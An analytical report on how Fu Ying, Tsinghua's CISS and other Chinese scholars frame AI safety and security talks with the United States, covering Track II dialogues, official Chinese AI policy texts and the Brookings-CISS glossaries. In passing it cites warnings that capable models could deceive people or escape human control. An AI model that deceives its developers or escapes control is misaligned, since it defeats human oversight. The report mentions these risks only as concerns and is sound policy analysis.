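# How Fu Ying, CISS and Chinese state think tanks frame AI security dialogue with the West

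## Fu Ying, CISS and China's official positions on AI

Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019, CISS has held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence and security with American experts, and later with European ones. The subjects range from autonomous weapons and software that advises commanders to the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Fu and her colleagues publicly argue for such talks. Much of their language also appears in the Chinese government's own statements on AI, chiefly the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Western analysts disagree about how to interpret that overlap.

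### Fu Ying's career

Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and worked mostly on Asia. She served with a UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992, became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998 and took over the ministry's Asian department in 2000, according to CISS's *FU Ying*. She was ambassador to Australia from 2004 to 2007 and to the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009, then spent four years as vice foreign minister, first for European and later for Asian affairs. In 2013 she moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee until 2018 and was also the congress's spokesperson.

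None of those posts was about technology. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu begins her account of AI with a November 2019 forum in Beijing, where she discussed the subject with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

People usually describe Fu as a former official, which is right today but was only partly right when the talks began. In 2018, the year CISS opened, she became vice-chair of the same legislative committee in the next congress. She still held that post in October 2019, when CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, started their joint project on AI-enabled weapons. The biographical note to her essay now lists all her government posts as past. Da Wei, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, directs CISS, and Fu does not appear on its published committee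 and staff lists.

### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers, who cannot commit their governments. The formal US-China AI dialogue and its emergency channel for AI incidents, discussed in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), are Track I. CISS's meetings with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, are Track II.

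Participants in Track II talks cannot commit their governments, so they can try out ideas that officials can later adopt or disown freely. But this is of little use unless officials hear about the ideas. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes one group of American and Chinese experts as part of a dialogue "whose work helps inform official discussions".

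Chinese officials also brief CISS scholars. In June 2026 a CISS delegation went to Geneva for UN consultations on military AI and held Track II meetings with both its Western partners on the last day. According to CISS (2026), China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on China's positions during the visit and encouraged it to continue its academic work. At the UN consultations Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, drew on official documents to explain China's understanding of key terms in military AI. Within one week, a university scholar had set out government positions in a UN session and met Americans and Europeans in a private capacity. Western think-tank staff also explain their governments' policies abroad, and there is nothing irregular in this, but listeners have to keep asking in which role a CISS scholar is speaking.

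### What kind of body CISS is

CISS opened on 7 November 2018 and describes itself as a "university-based think tank". In its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), a report on the European talks, it also says that it does research commissioned by national ministries, naming the foreign, science and finance ministries. The report does not give figures or specify whether any of the commissioned projects concern AI. *Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy*, an introduction to the centre on the website China-US Focus, describes its mission as identifying "external security risks that might pose threats to China".

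Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee, heads CISS's management committee. Party committees routinely lead China's public universities, so his role marks CISS as an ordinary part of Tsinghua. It is not evidence that CISS is a special arm of the state or that it is outside the state's reach.

CISS's fellows include retired officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The best known abroad is Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel. He joined the military in 1979 and later worked in the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Zhou Bo*. The CISS fellows' page lists him as a senior fellow and Li Li, a former professor at the PLA's National Defense University, as a non-resident fellow. The academic committee includes Yao Yunzhu, a senior adviser at the China Association of Military Science.

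Scholars from current military institutions also attend CISS's meetings. On 18 May 2026 CISS held a seminar on frontier AI risks and the room for cooperation between China and the United States. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists the National Defense University and the technology company Alibaba's research institute among the institutions represented by "more than ten" participants. The agenda included the Track II talks then under way with the Americans. Six weeks later the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution, sent people to a seminar on military AI (CISS, 2026). Zhou moderated the session on managing risks, which also covered confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as a contact point or an incident notice, that lower the risk of misreading the other side.

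These records show that people from PLA institutions take part in discussions in which CISS considers its talks with Americans, but not that the PLA directs those talks. The published accounts do not report what any military scholar argued. The link poses a risk for foreign partners, since their remarks may reach the PLA. It also gives them a reason to attend, because talks about military AI with Chinese scholars who had no access to military personnel would do little to change how either military behaves.

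### Whose position is it?

Four different things tend to run together in Western accounts of bodies like CISS.

- A government position is a statement that a ministry issues or that an official delivers in office. The Global AI Governance Initiative is one, and so is an ambassador's speech at the UN.
- Commissioned advice is research that a ministry orders. The ministry can ignore it, and outsiders seldom see it. The projects that CISS does for three ministries fall here.
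- A scholar's own view appears under the scholar's name and binds nobody. Fu's essays are of this sort, but personal authorship need not mean distance from the government. In her essay on Kissinger's book, Fu introduces Chinese AI policy with the words "Guided by President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy" and then goes through official documents from 2019 to 2025 without faulting any of them.
- A military link is a fact about someone's career or employer. Zhou Bo has one, and his articles are still not PLA policy. For that the defence ministry has a spokesperson, Jiang Bin, whose words in March 2026 Xinhua reported in *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

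Other Chinese institutions have different ties to the state. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is closer to the state than a university centre is, though its researchers publish under their own names. One of them, Fang Ning, sits on CISS's academic committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also sent people to the May seminar, belongs to the industry ministry and does technical research for it, so its work on testing AI is usually closer to commissioned advice. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences are tied to the military through their jobs. A paper from any of the three may show where official thinking is heading, but none of them can declare a Chinese position on its own authority.

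### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later China's UN mission sent the text to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Initiative had forerunners on Fu's list, which begins with eight principles from a science ministry committee in 2019 and includes a 2021 position paper on the military use of AI.

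The official English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is just over two pages long. It states principles but has no signatories, deadlines or complaints procedure. Most of its sentences begin "we should", "we call on" or "we oppose", and "we" generally means all countries. It therefore does not legally commit China to anything, but its exact wording matters politically because other governments can quote it back at Beijing.

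The document's paragraph on testing states that "R&D entities" should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". To act on this, a government would have to require it of its own laboratories. The document does not define human control or specify who would check it, and it places no matching duty on an army that uses the finished system. Its only sentence on military AI calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude". It does not mention nuclear weapons.

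On testing, China favours an assessment system "based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier AI. That commits it in principle to building such a system at home. China leaves open what the levels are, who does the testing, whether foreigners can see the results and what happens to a model that fails.

For most developing countries, the most important part of the document is its call for all states to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The reference to "social system" means that a country's form of government is not a ground for excluding it. China also calls for sharing AI knowledge, open-source release and help for poorer countries, but names no amounts. It wants joint action against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. China's position is therefore that non-state actors should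 be kept from dangerous capabilities, but no state should deny AI to another. The document does not explain how a model can be free for anyone to download and still be kept from terrorists.

In the next lines, which contain the sharpest demand, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the description exactly fits US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As Chinese officials use it, this provision requires almost nothing of China itself. Read literally, it would apply equally to any Chinese embargo on materials that foreign chipmakers need.

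China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits it to little, and China does not specify what powers the institution would have. It also wants decisions to be based on consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Requiring consensus would let any member, including China, block a rule it disliked.

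The clause closest to a rule of conduct gets less attention. It calls on countries to "strictly abide" by each other's laws when they supply AI products, and states that China opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A government with a complaint about a Chinese chatbot or influence campaign could cite this clause against Beijing, but would have no forum in which to bring the complaint.

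### From the 2025 Action Plan to the new organisation

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) came out of the annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points keep the principle of sovereignty, tiered risk management and aid for developing countries. The plan makes the UN "the main channel" and backs two bodies there, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adds information-sharing and emergency response for AI risks, as well as "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would accept another's test results. These platforms are the most concrete safety proposal in either document, but they appear in a list of ways to help developing countries. The earlier attack on exclusive groups is reduced to a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan still includes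 controllability, but it doesn't use the phrase "human control" or mention military AI.

China has dealt with military AI separately. In March 2026 the defence ministry's Jiang Bin, responding to reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), reports that Shen repeated the point at the UN consultations in Geneva on 15 June and added the words "at all times". This goes well beyond the 2023 text, because the requirement for human control now covers weapons as well as laboratories. However, "relevant" is undefined, and Shen also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend. He wanted a framework based on consensus and wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role",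 a less enthusiastic phrase than "main channel".

That meeting was the first of its kind under UN auspices. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported that it ended without agreement on measures, that Russia opposed anything binding and that the United States did not attend. China can fairly point to its own attendance, but attending a meeting commits a country to little. Earlier in the year, China and the United States had both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

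Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 made human control part of China's main AI policy again. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), links it to laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are tasks for governments. Xi also called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, restating the 2023 complaint about barriers. His firmest promises were to developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Observers can check whether China delivers these by counting them, which they cannot do with the safety language.

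The day before, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, had signed the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Unlike the Initiative, the agreement is a treaty. 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that China was the first to ratify it, in November, by which time the organization had 38 founding members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives the purposes as cooperation, governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The ministry mentions no power to inspect laboratories or to bind members, and its spokesperson named practical cooperation with the Global South as the focus.

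The organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter but stands outside the UN, which is in tension with three years of Chinese statements about the UN's central place. Beijing says the two are compatible. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave that position some support when he called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and argued that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group saw rivalry, telling Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that the organisation could be viewed as China's reply to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Both readings can be true, and membership is open to all countries.

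All these texts are addressed to the world at large, but in October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke specifically about China and the United States. He told two American visitors that the two countries have "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Fu says she made much the same point about the two countries' responsibility at the Beijing forum in 2019. The resemblance does not prove that her work influenced the ministry, which may have reached its position independently.

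### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In English-language debates on AI, safety usually concerns systems that fail or escape control, while security concerns attackers, theft and rival states. *Anquan* covers all of these, as well as public order. The English text of the Initiative makes "ensuring social security" a premise of AI development, where "social security" means the safety of society rather than pensions.

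Official English translations render *anquan* as "security", "safety" or both. The 2023 text says AI should become "more secure, reliable, controllable", while the matching list in the Action Plan begins with "safety". The summary of Xi's Shanghai speech uses "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. *Anquan* is also the second half of the Chinese term for national security, so Xi used the same word in that speech for what he wanted governments to strengthen and, as part of "national security", for the concept he accused others of stretching too far.

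In talks with foreigners, a Chinese proposal for cooperation on AI *anquan* may concern a model that deceives its developers, an attack on a power grid, or content that the authorities consider destabilising. Interpreters have to translate the word as either "safety" or "security", often without knowing which the speaker meant. An American who hears "security" will probably think first of the rivalry between China and the United States.

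## The case Fu Ying and her colleagues make for cooperation

Fu Ying counts that rivalry as itself a danger to AI safety. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) writes that people in China worry about AI safety mostly on two levels, the problems of systems already used in fields such as finance and healthcare and the risks of future systems. She then adds "geopolitical interference" as a "third level of concern". Listing a quarrel between governments alongside faulty software is less odd in Chinese than in English, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, the Chinese account of remarks she made in Paris that month, uses this word.

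She traces the idea to a 2019 conversation in Beijing, when Henry Kissinger asked for the Chinese view of AI safety. In the article, Fu recalls replying that people should be able to keep AI under control as long as the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

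In her essay on Kissinger's book, Fu remembers the exchange a little differently. She asks whether the two countries will work together or use technology to weaken and harm each other. Kissinger answers that the fundamental challenge is whether they are entering a truly adversarial relationship, and warns that if so, they would compete across the entire world. The essay also connects the meeting with the New Economy Forum, whereas the article connects it with the China Development Forum. Both versions are her recollections, but they agree on the substance. In both, her 2019 remarks give the two countries joint responsibility and blame neither.

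The essay is undated, and parts of it look older than others. It covers Chinese policy up to 2025, but its account of American policy stops in May 2023, and it describes the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as still forthcoming. So when Fu complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China, she probably means Joe Biden's administration before it held official AI talks with China in May 2024. Later in the essay, she lists dialogue with the United States among China's achievements.

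### The argument in five steps

Fu has not set out her case as a formal argument. Pieced together from the article, the essay and her remarks in Paris, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI endangers everyone.
2. No country can manage the danger alone.
3. China and the United States lead in AI, so they bear a special responsibility for managing it.
4. American restrictions on Chinese technology are what blocks cooperation between them.
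5. Work on AI safety must therefore "transcend geopolitical interference".

### Shared danger and special responsibility

Fu says little in her own voice about why AI is dangerous. In the essay, she mostly relays the fears of Kissinger and his co-authors that AI reaches conclusions in ways people cannot follow, that it could make cyber and nuclear weapons more destructive, and that software leaves fewer traces for inspectors than missiles do. She adds AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that the technology may one day control human beings. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), her colleague Zhou Bo argues more modestly that people understand AI's benefits better than its possible harms, and that this uncertainty can itself heighten fear.

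Many Western scientists share these worries, so this is the least contested part of the case. The appeal to shared danger is stronger for loss of control than for military AI, the subject CISS and Brookings began with. A powerful system that escaped human control would threaten all countries, while a better-guided drone helps one army against another.

The claim that no country can cope alone is also only partly true. A government can test its own country's models and guard its own laboratories without foreign help, but it cannot by itself prevent another government from misreading an accident. Xiao Qian of CISS develops this point in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that CISS published after the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May 2026 to open an official AI dialogue.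 The collection describes several ways in which the two countries could stumble into a crisis. Xiao warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and may assume the worst. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, applies the same thought to fake videos. Dong writes that when trust is low, people give anything unclear its worst interpretation, and AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". The risk of misreading is a better argument for talks than Fu's general appeal to humanity, because two rivals can only reduce it together.

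Fu says the United States and China lead in different parts of AI. American companies are ahead "in the virtual world", meaning cutting-edge models, and China is ahead "in the real world", where it applies AI widely. She thinks combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI. It is reasonable to hold countries more responsible for a risk when they create most of it and can do most about it. By her own account, though, the two countries would not share responsibility equally. American companies would answer for more of the risk from frontier models, and China for more of the risk from everyday use.

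Lu Chuanying of Tongji University draws a similar contrast in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writing that the United States concentrates resources on ever more capable models while China spreads computing power and AI applications through its economy. Lu adds that China's strategy documents do not explicitly mention artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason across all fields. An American official could fairly ask what China would bring to talks about systems its own plans do not name. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, offer political weight as one answer. They contend that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to influence the rest of the world, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from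 the newsletter AI Safety in China.

### Do American restrictions block cooperation?

Fu writes that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" have been "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". The Chinese account from Tsinghua CISS is blunter, describing a technological "blockade" and "suppression" that have poisoned cooperation worldwide. This claim could be an explanation of why cooperation is limited, a judgment about who is at fault, or a condition for further cooperation, and how well it holds up depends on which is meant.

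This explanation is too strong. US chip controls were in force when the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and when their presidents agreed that November that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after that, but the freeze ended in 2026 while the controls were still in place. That September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

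In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their dispute over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed fresh US curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce. The restrictions do not stop the governments from talking, but they may limit what each is prepared to share. Bessent said the new dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which is useful but far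 from joint research.

As a judgment of who is at fault, Fu's claim leaves out China's own actions. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in response to US tariffs, and ABC News reported that the restrictions cut supplies to other countries as well as to the United States. Washington also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing replies that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. Fu's article predates the rare-earth restrictions, but the June 2026 collection does not mention them.

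A more awkward omission concerns Chinese attitudes to cooperation itself. Fu's own colleague Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that in Western security thinking, rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation". On that view, formal cooperation on sensitive technology with a country one deeply distrusts carries more risk than benefit. If Xiao is right, Chinese reluctance would not end as soon as Washington lifted its controls.

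Fu does not openly make the removal of controls a condition for talks, and CISS has kept meeting the Americans with the controls still in place. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) hints at a condition, reporting that she called on the two countries to respect each other's "core interests and major concerns". That is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, in which "core interests" include Taiwan, and it does not appear in her article. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more explicit. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised, Cai writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States defines alone.

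A good reply on Fu's behalf is that American policy does narrow scientific contact. She notes in the essay that between 2010 and 2021 Chinese and American researchers wrote more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries. Members of Congress have since introduced a bill to restrict cooperation with Chinese research institutions, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good*. The Biden administration's network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, left China out. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese delegates saw the network as a way for the West to set the rules for testing without them. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access in China, ABC News reported, which makes it harder for Chinese safety researchers to study some of the strongest American models.

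All of this reduces safety somewhat, but very little of it results from the chip controls. Two scientists can still compare how they test a model for deception when processor sales are banned, though a ban on working with each other's universities might prevent it. Washington could loosen the limits on research while keeping those on chips, and Fu's case would be more persuasive to Americans if she separated the two.

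Her conclusion also doesn't depend on the claim about restrictions. If AI endangers everyone and neither country can handle it alone, they have reason to cooperate regardless of who started the quarrel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes roughly this position. ABC News reported that in September 2026 he urged the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress, but also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation. Many Chinese readers will find it self-serving of Amodei to call for both restrictions and cooperation, but if safety work really should rise above geopolitics, it should continue while the two countries argue about chips.

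### The Paris panel with Yoshua Bengio

Fu put much of this case to a Western audience in February 2025, at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the AI summit in Paris. She sat beside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, said the Chinese translation was around 400 pages and admitted she had not finished it. Tsinghua CISS's account omits the jokes. In it, she says the report received much attention in China and praises its statement that societies and governments will decide which path AI takes.

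Fu Ying also teased the AI safety institutes about their name. She said China had chosen to make its own equivalent a network because there were already lots of institutes and the word "network" emphasised collaboration. In the more formal version of her remarks from Tsinghua CISS, she explains that a network lets every ministry, company and institution take part. The network's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

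Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and expected it mainly to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. The American and British institutes had by then jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Calling CnAISDA their "equivalent" was therefore fair to its diplomatic role, but not to its work. Its leaders do take extreme risks seriously. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI, names the computer scientist Andrew Yao among them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and quotes his warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after the announcement in Paris.

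The sharpest disagreement was over open-source models, which anyone can download, examine and adapt. Fu argued that they give people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the secrecy of the big companies "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that open-source models also give criminals access to the technology. The BBC reported that he conceded problems were easier to spot in the Chinese model DeepSeek than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

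Fu was right that outsiders can inspect open models, but Bengio was also right that people can misuse them, and his concession to her does not answer that objection. If outsiders find a flaw in an open model, its developer can fix the next version, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. Fu's article accepts that open source "carries risks" but does not weigh them, and the Global AI Governance Initiative has the same gap. The gap is harder to ignore given Xiao's worry that individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

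Fu was milder about relations between the two countries in the BBC's report than in print. She called it "very unfortunate" that relations were getting worse as the science advanced, and the BBC did not report her blaming either government. The passage about American efforts to block China comes from her article and from the CISS account, which also draws on a speech she gave at a closed-door dinner. The BBC also quoted her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems", where the CISS version has "risks and challenges have emerged".

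### Where her colleagues put the weight

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao criticizes the idea of an "AI race" more than any particular restriction. Xiao argues that the idea hides how much AI still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders. Xiao also argues that it rewards speed, so developers share less and give safety a lower priority, and that it breeds suspicion, because each side comes to see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

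She has some Western support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology leaders promoted the story of an AI race, including through an open letter to Trump headed "America Must Win the AI War". However, in *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, urges the Chinese government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to win foreign markets for Chinese AI with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary. Di speaks for himself, as Xiao does, but his article is evidence that the race also has Chinese enthusiasts, whom Xiao's essay does not mention.

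Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, spends less time on blame. He separates competition over chips, models and export controls from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and wants the two governments to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" on the shared risks while they compete. He is also less critical of Washington than Fu is. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he sees Washington as recognizing, under both parties, that the United States has to keep engaging China on AI. The obstacles he names include the sensitivity of nuclear weapons, the difficulty of verification and a lack of strategic trust, which are problems for both countries.

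Sun denies that cooperation would create a "G2", an arrangement in which two powers run the world's affairs. He says the two countries' responsibility comes from their capabilities. The denial matters to Beijing, which presents itself as the champion of developing countries' equal say in AI. It is not wholly convincing, since Sun also expects the two countries to lead and other governments to follow. Cai is firmer, saying that global governance of AI must include the developing world and cannot become a club of a few technological powers.

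Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, is the least reassuring of the contributors to the collection by Xiao and colleagues. On military AI, Qi writes, "neither side is willing or likely to make concessions" on its own initiative. Each country fears falling behind and also hopes to use the technology to change the balance in its favour. They could "win the race but lose security". Better sensors, for example, might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Qi still favours talks, but warns that recognising a common risk is not enough to break a cycle of suspicion. This is a serious problem for Fu, who argues directly from shared danger to the need for cooperation, because two countries can agree about a danger and still each decide that falling behind is worse.

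Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences emphasizes the role of governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao rejected talk of a "tech war" and argued that the two countries should regulate AI together because of its existential risks, according to China Daily's *Panelists*. Zhao also called for reviving the official AI dialogue, four months before the presidents agreed to one. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

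### Compared with the official line

Most of Fu's argument would fit into a Chinese government statement. Wang Yi's October 2026 remarks on responsibility resemble hers, and Xinhua reported that he also called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, calls the two countries the "two global powerhouses" of AI. In *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, Tian judged the commentary one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of where AI fits into the relationship.

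The party's media also blame Americans for the obstacles, but since the May summit they have been careful about whom they blame. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) credits both presidents with constructive exchanges but accuses "some U.S. institutions, technology companies and political figures" of smearing Chinese AI and putting up barriers. In 2025 Fu had written simply of "US efforts". The newer wording lets Beijing keep complaining without blaming Trump.

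The scholars go beyond the official line mainly when they describe China as a competitor. Qi notes that China has repeatedly said it does not seek an AI arms race, and adds that neither country is willing to look weak. Qi also credits the US Defense Department for its rules on human judgement over autonomous weapons, and finds American principles of responsible military AI close in spirit to Chinese ones. Xiao goes further in her remark about trust, tracing part of the difficulty to China's own diplomatic habits. These remarks depart from the government position that China is always ready to cooperate and others stand in the way, but they remain general. None of the five essays in the June collection names a Chinese policy that makes cooperation harder, whereas Xiao directly asks Washington for "a shift in mindset".

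## What the Chinese side asks for in Track II talks

Besides a change of attitude, Chinese participants in the Track II talks want specific measures, from limits on weapons to a pause in sanctions. The meetings are private, so the public record consists mostly of essays and summaries by participants. It is rarely clear from these which proposals the Chinese team made to the other side and which its members only published.

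### The talks with Brookings

Brookings approached Fu Ying with the idea for the talks after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, Xiao Qian recalled in a Brookings webinar about them, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, helped lead the first three meetings, each a day long. The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. The money came from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

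Both teams kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen each published an essay in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The teams have since held about two rounds a year, with in-person meetings in third countries (Xiao and Zhu, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, 2024). By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds. The Chinese team listed in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) consists mostly of academics. It also includes two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

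Before the early rounds, each side wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said in the webinar that these memos weakened one argument for haste, which is that a military has a reason to cut corners if it believes the other side is ignoring the dangers. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, later wrote scenarios about an accident that either country could have caused. At some meetings, Chinese and American experts played through these scenarios on the same team.

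### What the glossary does

The teams also found that they were using the same words for different things. In 2023 they set up a working group on terminology. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 appearing on both lists. That September the group still planned to publish a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In August 2024 the two institutions instead published parallel glossaries, one by each team. They added nine terms about AI risk in March 2025 and "loss of control" in January 2026. Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", but the published definitions often differ.

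The American and Chinese experts define "autonomous weapon" differently. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. This includes a drone that picks its own targets even if a soldier can call it back. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a paper that the Chinese government wrote for UN talks in 2022. That paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without human control for the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the target or situation, and it learns in ways that people cannot predict.

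A drone that a soldier can call back doesn't have the third feature, so it is not "unacceptable". If a Chinese delegate proposes a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, the ban would still allow nearly all drones that pick their own targets, since few armies want a weapon they can't switch off. An American without the glossary may think the offer covers every such drone. With both definitions on paper, the Americans can see how little it covers and ask for more. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who joined Track II talks with Chinese experts around 2020, said the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

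### Limits on weapons

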